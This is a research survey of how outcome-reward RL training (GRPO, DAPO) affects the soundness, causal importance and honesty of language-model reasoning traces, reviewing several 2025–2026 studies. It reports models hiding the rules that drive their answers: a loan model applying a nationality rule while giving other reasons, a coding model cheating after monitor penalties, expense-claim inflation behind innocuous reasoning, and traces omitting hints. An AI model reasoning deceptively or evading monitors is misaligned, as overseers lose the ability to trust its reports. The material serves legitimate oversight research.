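Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available base model with 32 billion weights, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had made by training the base model on 17,000 mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model again caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. It was smaller on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model could solve those problems properly given enough attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which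 has many physics questions and free-form answers.

The measure removes correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, such as one of the base model's solutions to a geometry problem. The problem asks about every rhombus with its corners on a certain hyperbola and its diagonals crossing at the origin. The solution treats the rhombus as a square, which does not follow, and then places the crossing point away from the origin, contradicting the problem. Its algebra still leads to 480, the official answer.

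For a single sample, CoT-Pass@K equals the probability of a right answer times the share of right answers with correct traces, so a model that became more accurate without reasoning any better would still score higher. Wen and colleagues tracked the second factor, $s'$ in the formula above, separately in their own repeat of the DAPO training. It rose from the first 20 steps and kept rising on average, for both easy and hard questions. According to the preprint of their paper, accuracy on hard questions improved faster than the share of correct traces did.

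They also fine-tuned fresh copies of the base model on traces from different stages of the run, and later traces produced more accurate models. Fine-tuning on traces from the finished DAPO model almost reproduced that model's accuracy. Surprisingly, the improvement from early to late traces also held for traces in which the judge had found errors. The late errors may have been minor, or much of a trace's usefulness for training may depend little on whether every step is right.

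The gain in soundness did not extend to every kind of model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had already learned to reason by imitating traces from a stronger model, a process called distillation. RLVR on mathematics made it more accurate on a single try, but even CoT-Pass@K showed no distinct gap between the model before and after RLVR at large $K$. On programming problems, RLVR raised Pass@K for the same model. Wen and colleagues used no judge for these problems because they considered a lucky success much less likely when the code is run.

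### A model as the judge of the steps

Nobody can check this many traces by hand, so the results depend on a judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight reasoning model. Wen and colleagues told it to look for calculation errors, logical errors, misused concepts and missing steps, even if the final answer was correct, and then to answer yes or no. It checked each trace three times, and they reported results for traces that passed at least once, at least twice, and all three times.

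If the judge wrongly passes a bad trace with probability $p$ and its three attempts are independent, the trace passes the strictest rule with probability only $p^3$. The attempts are probably not independent, though, because a judge that misses a plausible mistake once is likely to miss it again. The manual checks focused on hard problems where the base model had a few right answers and the judge had rejected every trace. They confirmed that those rejections were justified, but they provide less evidence of how many bad traces the judge accepted. Such wrong acceptances are the main concern with a trained model, because its mistakes may be harder to spot.

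The judge also penalises omissions, so a model can score higher by writing out more of its working. The reasoning is sounder if the added steps support the conclusion, but the higher score doesn't show whether the model used those steps to reach its answer.

### The theorem and the condition it needs

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning under one main condition, which they call the Logic Prior: correct traces lead to correct answers more often than incorrect traces do. In the notation used here, that is $a > g$. The average reward in a large group of samples is $\mu = sa + (1-s)g$, so a sound trace beats the average by $a - \mu = (1-s)(a-g)$. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards gives the average advantages:

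$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-s)(a-g)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = -\frac{s(a-g)}{\sigma}.$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $a = 0.9$, a sound trace's average advantage is +0.88 if $g$ is 2%, +0.44 if $g$ is 50%, and zero if $g$ is 90%. The theorem is correct, but its conclusion depends largely on the condition, and it covers only the questions used in training. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail when a base model has absorbed biases or false beliefs that happen to produce right answers, in which case training reinforces them.

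The argument also applies to properties other than soundness. Their preprint applies it to length by replacing "correct and incorrect" with "long and short". If long traces are right more often, GRPO makes traces longer, and the extra length may be useless on simple problems.

The same condition appears in research on faulty graders. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied GRPO with a checker that sometimes rewards bad solutions and sometimes rejects good ones. They derived that the outcome depends on the sign of $J$, the rate at which the checker passes good solutions minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. If $J$ is positive, the bad solutions disappear, and noise only slows this down. If $J$ is zero, the mix does not change systematically, and if $J$ is negative, the bad solutions take over. In experiments with a 3-billion-weight model writing Python, they deliberately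 corrupted the rewards and found that accuracy went from improving to declining as $J$ went from positive to negative.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a right answer from flawed steps is a false positive if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning. An answer key is then a faulty grader of reasoning, with $J = a - g$. On this reading, the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that unsound traces should eventually vanish whenever $a$ stays above $g$, however small the difference.

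Unsound traces did not vanish in the DAPO run. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the fully learned training questions correctly almost every time, yet the median share of those correct answers with sound traces was only about 70%. Together, these figures imply that $g$, the share of unsound traces that end in the right answer, had risen to nearly 1. If 99% of the answers to a question are right and 30% of those right answers have unsound traces, then at least 96% of the unsound traces must have ended in the right answer. Wen and colleagues had expected $g$ to fall as training removed spurious shortcuts, but on these questions it seems to have risen, unless the judge was rejecting many sound traces.

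When all the sampled answers in a group are correct, GRPO gets no signal from that group, so the filter can't remove the remaining bad traces. Rad and colleagues held their checker's error rates fixed within each experiment, but here the error rate depends partly on the model being trained, which can learn to give the right answer regardless of the reasoning it has written.

### Small models answering from a passage

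Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* that outcome-only training made traces worse. They gave small reasoning models a passage and a question about it. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then judged whether the passage supported each sentence of the trace. They call a supported sentence "faithful", which differs from Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of the word because a supported sentence can still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

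The traces were poor even before training. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the results were as follows.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the passage supports | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| Traces with no unsupported sentence | 6.0% | 28.4% |
| Traces with no unsupported sentence among those most relevant to the answer | 39.1% | 52.9% |

Nie and colleagues then trained the 1.5-billion-weight model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. As training went on, the passage supported more of the model's answers, but more of its traces contained at least one unsupported sentence. They attribute this to GRPO reinforcing every sentence before a correct answer, including the unsupported ones.

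That explanation is incomplete, because training on a correct answer also reinforces the supported sentences in its trace. The net effect depends on whether traces with unsupported sentences succeed less often, and overall they did. In the untrained 1.5-billion-weight model, 21% of sentences were unsupported in traces with correct answers, against 41% in traces with incorrect ones. If the same pattern held within each question, favoring traces with correct answers should by itself have reduced the share of unsupported sentences.

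Clean traces and right answers may not have gone together within each question. An easy passage can lead to both, so they can be correlated across questions even if neither causes the other. GRPO compares only traces for the same question. If the model can copy a name or date from the passage regardless of what it has written, then $a$ is close to $g$ and GRPO does little to favor the clean trace.

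Longer traces are also more likely to fail this measure, because one unsupported sentence fails the whole trace. If each sentence had an independent 20% chance of being unsupported, a trace of 12 sentences would pass 7% of the time and a trace of 24 sentences only 0.5%. Training that made traces longer would lower the pass rate even if individual sentences were no worse. The methods did differ in length, with ordinary GRPO generating about eight times as many tokens on Qwen3-1.7B as the paper's own method, which also rewards individual steps.

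The GRPO run was also unusual because the 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy score fell from 44.9 to 38.7, averaged over five test sets. This score measures word overlap with the reference answer. The run is therefore not a clear case of a model learning to answer better while reasoning worse.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether the unsupported sentences did harm. For questions the models had answered correctly, they had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the false statements in the traces. The 1.5-billion-weight model then gave unsupported answers 59% of the time, and Qwen3-1.7B did so 49% of the time. These rates are somewhat inflated because the test kept the most damaging of five candidate questions each time. Still, many of the false statements seem to reflect real misreadings that happened not to affect the original answer.

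On a similar set of attack questions, GRPO raised the smaller model's share of supported answers from 41% to 53%. Part of this gain is probably an artefact, because the questions came from the untrained model's own mistakes, which a different model would be less likely to make. The result still suggests that traces can get messier without the answers getting worse.

### Scarce examples, wrong keys and no keys

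Some of the disagreement may come from the models used. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They had a model judge whether each trace contained the information needed to justify its answer and was logically consistent with it.

In the first setting, the models were trained on only eight questions. The table shows how long each model took to come within 1% of its highest training reward, and how much its accuracy on MATH-500 had improved by then.

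| Model | Steps until the reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |

Llama reached a high reward fastest but generalised least to new problems. In mathematics, a far smaller share of Llama's correct answers than of Qwen's came with a trace that supported them. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama had memorised many of the answers. Memorising is easy when eight questions are repeated over hundreds of steps, and it drives $g$ towards 1. Their judge rated most of the science traces as supportive for every model, and Llama was comparable to Qwen on graph puzzles, so Llama's traces are not worse in general.

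The second setting replaced some of the correct answers in the key with the model's most common wrong answer. On those questions only a faulty trace can match the key, so the filter selects against sound reasoning. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the key corrupted, whereas Llama's performance deteriorated at 50%. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with a corrupted key as with a correct one. If the model's answers depended on sound reasoning, the false answers should have been harder to learn.

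The third setting had no answer key. One reward went to answers that matched the majority of the model's own samples, and another to answers the model gave with high confidence. The majority reward helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pre-training. The confidence reward eventually led to collapse in every case. An unsound trace can earn one of these rewards if its answer is common or the model is confident in it, so $a$ and $g$ are no longer reliably connected to the truth.

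Rahman and colleagues then tried to improve Llama before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one copy of the 3-billion-weight base model on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning traces, and another on the same problems with only the final solutions. The copy trained on traces later gave reasoning that supported its answers more often, and it learned more from training on just eight questions and from majority voting. Further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text strengthened the effect, and the model needed both this pre-training and the traces to do well with a corrupted answer key.

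They take this as evidence that supportive reasoning is what lets a model generalise. The experiment is consistent with this, but the traces also taught the model new methods and a longer, more careful style, either of which could have helped. A safer conclusion is that the filter's effect depends heavily on how the model already reasons.

### Why the results differ

| | Wen and colleagues | Nie and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
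|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Competition mathematics | Questions about a passage | Mathematics, science, graph puzzles |
| Starting model | Base model, 32 billion weights | Distilled model, 1.5 billion | Several, 1.5 to 8 billion |
| A trace passes if | The judge finds no error in it | The passage supports every sentence | It justifies the answer and agrees with it |
| Result | Share of good traces rises, then stalls on learned questions | Share of good traces falls | Good traces common in some models, rare in others |

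The three measures could disagree even about the same trace. If a model adds a true fact that the passage does not mention, the trace fails Nie and colleagues' test but could pass the other two. If the model makes a false assumption and reasons consistently from it to an answer, Rahman and colleagues' judge could pass the trace, but Wen and colleagues' judge should not. Only Wen and colleagues tested for something close to soundness as defined here, which means true steps that lead to the answer.

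The starting models differed in how much they had left to learn. A base model writes many careless traces, so a filter has many to remove. Nie and colleagues' GRPO curves come from a distilled model, one already trained to imitate a much stronger model's traces, and Wen and colleagues themselves found no clear gain in soundness for a distilled model in mathematics. Size may also matter. Nie and colleagues found that, before any further training, the passage supported 87.2% of the NewsQA answers from a 7-billion-weight model and 67.4% of those from its 1.5-billion-weight relative, although this compares answers, not traces.

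The task probably matters most, because it largely determines $g$. An untrained model that reasons badly about a new competition problem will usually get it wrong. Despite bad reasoning, it can often answer correctly when the answer is a phrase in the passage, and almost always when it has seen the question hundreds of times. On this account, the filter favours sound reasoning early in training on hard, varied problems, but this effect weakens as the model learns to answer those problems without sound reasoning. A direct test would sample many traces for each question throughout a run and measure how often the sound and unsound ones succeed, to see whether $a$ and $g$ converge.

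## Whether the answer depends on the trace

Late in the DAPO run, the model seemed to answer familiar questions correctly regardless of the reasoning it had written. If a model can do that, it would give the same answer without its trace, even if every step in the trace is true and leads to the right conclusion.

### How a sound trace can be idle

When a model writes its answer, its input contains both the question and the trace. The model can take the answer from the trace or compute it internally from the question. For example, one model might work out 264 + 964 in the trace and copy 1228 from the last line. Another might add the numbers internally and write out the same working without using it. Both models produce the same tokens and receive the same reward.

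In the earlier notation, traces are idle if $p_\theta(a^* \mid x, c) = p_\theta(a^* \mid x)$ for every trace $c$ the model might write. An outcome filter then leaves the mix of traces unchanged on average. The reward favors one of the two models over the other only if its route to the answer is more reliable. The model that relies on its written steps gets more reward on problems too long for the network to work out internally. If a single pass through the layers can settle the question, writing steps doesn't help, and each step is another chance to make an error.

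### Measuring importance and sufficiency

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, ICML, 2026) examines how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the way a model uses its reasoning traces. It introduces two measures.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) tests whether cutting the trace short changes the answer. Yu and colleagues keep only the first $k$ of the trace's $T$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it now gives to its original answer. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace, and average over every cutting point:

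$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

Bernoulli($p$) is the distribution of a yes-or-no event that happens with probability $p$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are by comparing each with their midpoint $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\text{JS}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

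With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the model gives the answer a 10% probability after a shortened trace and 90% after the full trace, the divergence is 0.53. The CIR is 0.42 if the probability jumps from 10% to 90% four-fifths of the way through the trace, and 0.05 if it jumps after the first tenth.

CIR can therefore be low even for a trace that the model needs. If the decisive step comes early and a long check follows, most cuts remove only the check. The sum also starts at one token, so it excludes the case of no trace.

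Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether the trace contains enough to reach the answer without the question. A program first deletes the answer wherever it appears in the trace, which leaves a trimmed trace $t'$. A second model, the verifier, then follows $t'$ to an answer twice, once with the question $q$ in view and once without it:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}(q, t') = \hat{y}(t')\big).$$

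Here $\hat{y}$ is the verifier's answer, so a trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. The verifier was GPT-4o mini, and replacing it with GPT-4.1 mini gave almost the same scores (correlation 0.97). Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a verifier can often fill in a missing step, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

A trace can score high on one measure and low on the other. The earlier trace, in which the model recalled 1228 and then checked it, would have high sufficiency and almost no importance. The column addition in made-up words would have high importance but low sufficiency, unless the verifier worked out what the words meant. Neither measure tests soundness, since a model can depend on a false step and a verifier can follow one.

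### What RLVR changed on 40 tasks

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that could follow instructions but had not been trained to write reasoning traces. Yu and colleagues took 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and grade. The tasks included geometry, ciphers, small sudokus, matrix operations and word sorting. They mostly chose tasks the model sometimes solved, so that it had something to learn from. For each task, they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples, with eight samples per question, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and a reward based on the answer.

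| | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the score fell | 19 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Correlation between scores before and after training | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Correlation between the change in score and the gain in accuracy | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.57 |

Accuracy improved, but importance fell on nearly half of the tasks, and on 18 of them it ended below 0.1. The two scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, and both tended to decline on tasks with smaller gains. The correlations in the second row show that traces that mattered at the start were more likely to matter at the end, which suggests that training mostly builds on the dependence that already exists.

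The traces differed by task. In geometry, the trained model worked out slopes and line equations and then found where the lines met. In a task that required applying a series of operations to a matrix, it learned to restate the operations without writing any of the intermediate matrices, although it got more answers right.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could learn many of these tasks without reasoning in writing. To check, they trained separate copies with a prompt that asked only for the answer. Copies that wrote traces were on average 5.3 points less accurate than these copies on tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, but 18 points more accurate on the other tasks. This control makes up for much of CIR's weakness, because a model that relies on one decisive early step in its trace should still be more accurate than a model that writes no trace. The control alone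 shows only that a model can learn the task without a trace, but together with the low CIR scores, it is good evidence that the trace-writing models also learned these tasks without relying on their traces.

The paper also infers that a model with near-zero CIR has decided on its answer before it starts to reason. But the cuts show only that the model can produce the answer whenever it has to. It may have decided early, or it may compute the answer from the question at the last moment.

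The same training setup gave better results on harder problems. On the most difficult level of the MATH competition problems, it raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Because that accuracy gain is 45 points, the 50-point line seen in the 40 puzzles is not a general threshold. The more likely cause of the improvement is that these problems have too many steps for the network to do internally. The result also fits Wen, Liu and colleagues' finding that the share of sound traces rose on competition mathematics.

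Other models followed the same broad pattern. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored low on both measures for most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version produced clear, sufficient traces on more tasks, but on some of those tasks its CIR was still close to zero. A reader would find it hard to notice the low CIR in these cases, because nothing in the text is vague or missing.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied two small models that already wrote long traces. During RLVR, a monitor reading the traces often became better at detecting what had influenced the answers, mainly in the first 300 of 800 training steps. This improvement came with more attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) to the prompt, and often with less attention from the answer to the trace. Attention is only a rough guide to causes,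 but the result suggests that a trace can become more informative to an observer without having more effect on the model's answer.

### Vestigial reasoning

A model may keep writing a trace even when its answer does not need one. An April 2025 essay, *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, compares such text to a vestigial organ, which remains after evolution has left it without a use. Its author had expected reinforcement learning to strip a trace down to the tokens that help, but came to think that training does not tend to do this by default.

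The argument depends on the uniform credit described earlier. Suppose a model must decide on loan applications, and the answer key approves all Canadians and rejects all Americans. The model has not yet learned this rule. It writes eight traces about one Canadian applicant, and six of them end in approval. Every token in those six traces gets an advantage of +0.58, including the tokens in remarks about a steady job or a small loan. The update makes those remarks more likely, and it also strengthens any direct link inside the network from "Canadian" to "approve".

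The written reasons and the direct link therefore develop at the same time. A trace that named nationality as the reason would also lead to the right decision, but a model that rarely writes such a trace has few chances to learn it. Once the direct link produces right decisions, naming the rule adds no reward. By then, most groups contain no wrong answers, so they provide no training signal. The model keeps writing whatever kind of trace it was writing at that point, because no term in the reward discourages it.

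In the essay's summary, training reinforces text that correlates with reward, whether or not the text causes it. This needs qualifying, because GRPO compares traces for the same question, which averages out coincidences over enough groups. Text that doesn't affect the answer can still spread by following an earlier sentence that does, or by chance in small groups. It can also be left over from a time when it was useful. For example, a model may need to write out an addition early in training and be rewarded for doing so, then learn to do the sum internally but still write it out. This last route seems to fit the biological comparison best.

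### The loan-approval experiments

The loan example comes from *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), a preliminary study in which Andy Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on invented loan applications. Each application gave the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The prompt asked the model to assess whether the applicant was likely to repay, but the answer key followed a hidden rule based on one attribute. The reward depended on the decision and the output format, not on the content of the reasoning.

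With the nationality rule, the model learned to make the expected decision within about 150 steps, and made it for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. Its traces never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, and usually only in a recap of the application. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, the model called a $1,090 deficit a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

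Arditi and colleagues tried other rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model learned all of them except the rule to approve only applicants whose highest qualification was a high school degree. GPT-4o mini judged whether each trace used the relevant attribute to justify the decision. For most rules, fairly few traces did, and the share changed only slightly during training. The exception was the sensible rule of approving people whose income exceeded their expenses.

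As the formula for a filter's effect predicts, these small changes tended to depend on accuracy. Training tended to make traces that used the attribute more common if they had been right more often than other traces before training, and rarer if they had been right less often. Under a rule that approved only people who spent more than they earned, an honest remark about a healthy surplus led to the wrong decision. The model learned instead to describe surpluses as too small to support a loan and deficits as too small to matter. The judge read traces one at a time, so it could not detect this inconsistency and counted such traces as using net income. Its figures therefore probably overstate how often traces revealed the rule.

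The researchers then tested whether the decisions depended on the traces. In some tests they removed the trace. In others they took traces that did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt, and kept all or part of the original trace.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 99.5% of decisions follow the rule |
| No trace, original prompt | 73.6% follow the rule |
| No trace, prompt asks only for a decision | 81.3% follow the rule |
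| Nationality swapped, full trace kept | About 85% of decisions stay as they were |
| Nationality swapped, trace kept but the model may add to it | 75% stay as they were |
| Nationality swapped, second half of the trace rewritten | About 37% stay as they were |

The essay on vestigial reasoning, for which Arditi tested the model without a trace, concludes that the model doesn't need its reasoning most of the time. That seems too strong, because half of the applicants were Canadian, so a model that ignored nationality would score 50%. If the model used the rule on some applications and guessed on the rest, a score of 73.6% means it used the rule on 47% of applications, and a score of 81.3% means it used the rule on 63%. The essay attributes the shortfall to the unfamiliar format, which is plausible, but the trace may also have helped the model apply the rule.

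The swapping tests show more clearly that the trace had an effect. When the trace conflicted with the prompt, the model usually followed the trace. This is compatible with the results from removing the trace, because a model can follow a trace without needing it to reach a decision. This model appears to have been able to use nationality directly, and also to infer the decision from a trace whose tone already depended on nationality. For example, a trace that ends by saying the applicant will struggle to repay clearly points to a rejection.

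Uniform credit can explain how the tone came to carry this information. Favourable remarks lead to approval, which is correct for Canadians and wrong for Americans, so training makes these remarks more common for Canadians and rarer for Americans. In this respect GRPO did favour text that helped to produce the rewarded answer, although the text explained the reason for that answer poorly.

A commenter on the study thought that with longer or more varied training, the model would stop depending on the trace and learn to use only the decisive word in the prompt. In the commenter's view, the model decides its answer early and stores it in the trace, and later tokens use the stored answer because nothing has yet made it unreliable. Arditi agreed with most of this description but pointed out that the study was about what models learn naturally, and that this model did use its traces. Nobody tested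 the prediction about longer training.

### Length penalties and unusual settings

Readers of the essay objected that, because idle text takes time and money to generate, a developer could subtract a small amount of reward for every extra token, and training would then remove whatever the answer did not need. The essay's author agreed that this would probably work but noted that a length penalty makes the reward depend on the trace as well as the outcome. In the loan task, the penalty would probably lead the model to write nothing, which would remove the clues that even an unreliable trace can hold about what the model learned. It might also push the model to pack its reasoning into fewer, less readable words. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports a case of this in a task about tracking coin flips, where a length penalty that conflicted with the task led to ambiguous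 abbreviations.

A 2026 test gives some support to both sides. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes GRPO runs on mathematics with Qwen3-4B and another small model, in which correct answers received less reward if they were longer than other correct answers to the same question. Traces became much shorter while Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, so much of the text had been unnecessary. The shorter traces were also more open about relying on hints in the prompt. But the training also shortened traces on tasks where length was useful. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long passage, the original Qwen3-4B checked word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked paragraph by paragraph and found no mistakes. Each model had only about 100 trials, so the drop is suggestive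 but not certain.

Traces sometimes shrink even without a length penalty. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B was trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, and by the end its traces read only "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the prompt's description of the format. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports nearly the same result for a model that read several candidate solutions and chose a final answer. Its traces quickly shrank to the format instruction, and a version trained to answer directly did only slightly worse. Both models came close to writing no reasoning at all, which the essay had assumed nobody expects. A token limit could contribute, since a trace that is cut off before the answer earns no reward. GRPO's original averaging could also contribute, since it reinforces short correct traces more strongly per token.

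Another objection was that the essay's examples came from unusual settings. In one, OpenAI had penalised a coding model when a monitor detected it writing about cheating, and the model then produced long, pointless attempts at the real problem before cheating anyway. The penalty could explain this behaviour without vestigial reasoning. Another commenter described a similar experiment with expense claims, in which training had also penalised open planning. The model inflated the amounts after innocent-looking reasoning, and continued to do so when the experimenter deleted the reasoning.

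The objection is weaker against the loan experiments, which rewarded only the decision and the format and tested the model on the kind of application it had trained on. It is even weaker against Yu and colleagues, who found that the answer did not depend on the trace in many ordinary puzzles. However, all of these models were small, and each trained on one narrow task for hundreds of steps or more, which gives a network an unusually good chance to learn the answers without using the trace.

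Most serious uses of reasoning models involve longer problems. A commenter asked whether vestigial text would appear in a proof that takes 20 lines, and the author replied that a model might do five lines' worth of reasoning in one pass and still write out all 20. The trace as a whole would then be necessary, but many of its lines would not be. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found a similar pattern when it estimated the causal effect of individual steps, mostly in mathematics. Only a small subset of steps affected the answer, and these were scattered among "decorative" ones. The method is approximate and can miss steps that matter only in combination, so it may overestimate the share of decorative steps.

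Other evidence shows that a trace's content affects the answer. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial traces and measured how their answers changed. The improvements came mainly from relevant content, not from the length or style of the added text. When a stronger model received an incorrect partial trace from a weaker one and had to answer immediately, its answer often stayed close to the weaker model's mistake, but it could often recover if allowed to continue reasoning. Reasoning models therefore do use the content of the traces they are given, though they may not need all of it.

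### Right answers after wrong steps in supervised training

STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning train a model to imitate complete traces. Two studies of small artificial problems show how a model's answers can come to depend on the trace under that kind of training. Both studies trained transformers from scratch so they could control the data exactly. Both found correct answers after incorrect traces, but they disagree about the effect of further training.

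In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models to compare, sort and look up entries in an invented database of 1,000 entities with numerical attributes. The training examples contained correct reasoning steps followed by correct answers. At intervals during training, the researchers measured the share of test questions that a model answered correctly but with an incorrect trace. This share was near zero at first, rose as the models began to find answers without the right steps, and fell back by the end. On harder versions of a task, it rose higher and fell later. The researchers conclude that right answers with wrong traces are a temporary phase, and they recommend training for longer.

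Their gap measures whether good traces and good answers occur together, which is weaker evidence than showing that the answers depend on the traces. A model that writes perfect steps and ignores them has a gap of zero. The comparison with models trained to answer directly is more informative about the value of the steps. The accuracies on questions about new entities were as follows.

| Task | With a trace | Answer only |
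|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three values | 96% | 91% |
| Sort three entities by value | 92% | 18% |
| Follow a chain of two relations | 100% | 0% |

The models needed the steps to follow a chain but hardly needed them to find a maximum. In a fourth task, where the models had to find the one entity that met two conditions, 93% of their intermediate steps were correct but only 1% of their answers were.

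In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) tested directly whether a model's answer depends on its trace. They trained three-layer models on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. A clean example reads 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. In some training examples, they replaced the 18 with a random number but left the answer at 96, so a correct answer followed a wrong step. In others, they corrupted the question. After training, they changed the middle step and checked whether the answer changed too.

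With clean data, the models relied on the middle step. They could have computed the answer from the question alone, but 18 − 19 is easier to compute than 2 × 9 − 19, and models seem to learn the simpler rule in training. They kept relying on the middle step while errors in the steps were rare, but switched to computing the answer from the question once errors passed a threshold. That threshold depended on how often the questions were also wrong. When the researchers made the first step harder, and so harder to skip, the models switched only at a higher error rate.

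The switch could also happen within a single run. With errors in 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps, the model first learned to follow the written step, then gave almost random answers whenever the step and the question disagreed, and finally learned to ignore the step. Wang and colleagues warn that long fine-tuning on traces may therefore make a model less faithful, which is nearly the opposite of what Pengmei and colleagues advise.

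The difference in training data explains much of why the two studies' results differ. Pengmei and colleagues trained only on correct steps, so nothing in training discouraged their models from relying on the trace. On clean data, the models in both studies learned to produce correct steps and answers. Wang and colleagues also trained on data with errors, where a model that relies on a wrong step gets the answer wrong. When steps are less reliable than questions, more training teaches the model to rely on the question.

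The training set that an outcome filter produces looks more like the noisy one. The questions are nearly always intact and the answers match the key, but some of the steps are wrong. In the DAPO run, the judge found faults in about 30% of the traces that reached the correct answer for a typical well-learned question. Fine-tuning on such a set rewards a model for reaching the listed answer even when the written steps point to a different one, if it can compute the answer internally. The comparison is imperfect because the errors in the experiment were random, while a model's own errors follow patterns and sometimes cancel out. Wang and colleagues also left reinforcement learning for future work. But their result gives a reason to care about unsound traces beyond the false statements they contain, because enough of them in the training data can teach a model to stop using its reasoning, including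 the correct parts.

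## Whether the trace admits what influenced the answer

Even when the steps are sound and the answer depends on them, a trace can leave out something in the prompt that swayed the answer. Readers can't spot the omission unless they already know what to look for, so researchers add a known influence to the prompt, usually a hint about the answer, and count how often the trace mentions it.

### The hint test

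The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question, usually a multiple-choice one, and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check how many of the traces for those questions mention the hint.

If 40 answers switch and 10 of the 40 traces mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 25%.

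In 2025 Anthropic published such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Some hints stated that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Claude mentioned these more worrying hints 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%. Traces that omitted the hints were on average much longer than those that mentioned them, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

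These percentages depend heavily on the grader. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three graders to the same 10,276 traces in which 12 openly available models had switched to a hinted answer. The share of traces counted as disclosing the hint was 74.4% with a list of word patterns, 82.6% with the same list backed up by a panel of three language models, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. The largest gap was for hints that appealed to a professor's authority, where the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. Many traces mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, and the two graders treated these traces differently. A change within one training run is therefore better evidence than a difference between studies, if the same grader scored every stage.

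Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace may omit a hint because any short account of a large computation is incomplete, not because the trace misrepresents the computation. They drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ hint-following traces would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% at $k = 16$ for one small model, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. But sampling more traces can only raise this chance. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time. A monitor usually has one trace to read, so the single-trace rate matters more for oversight.

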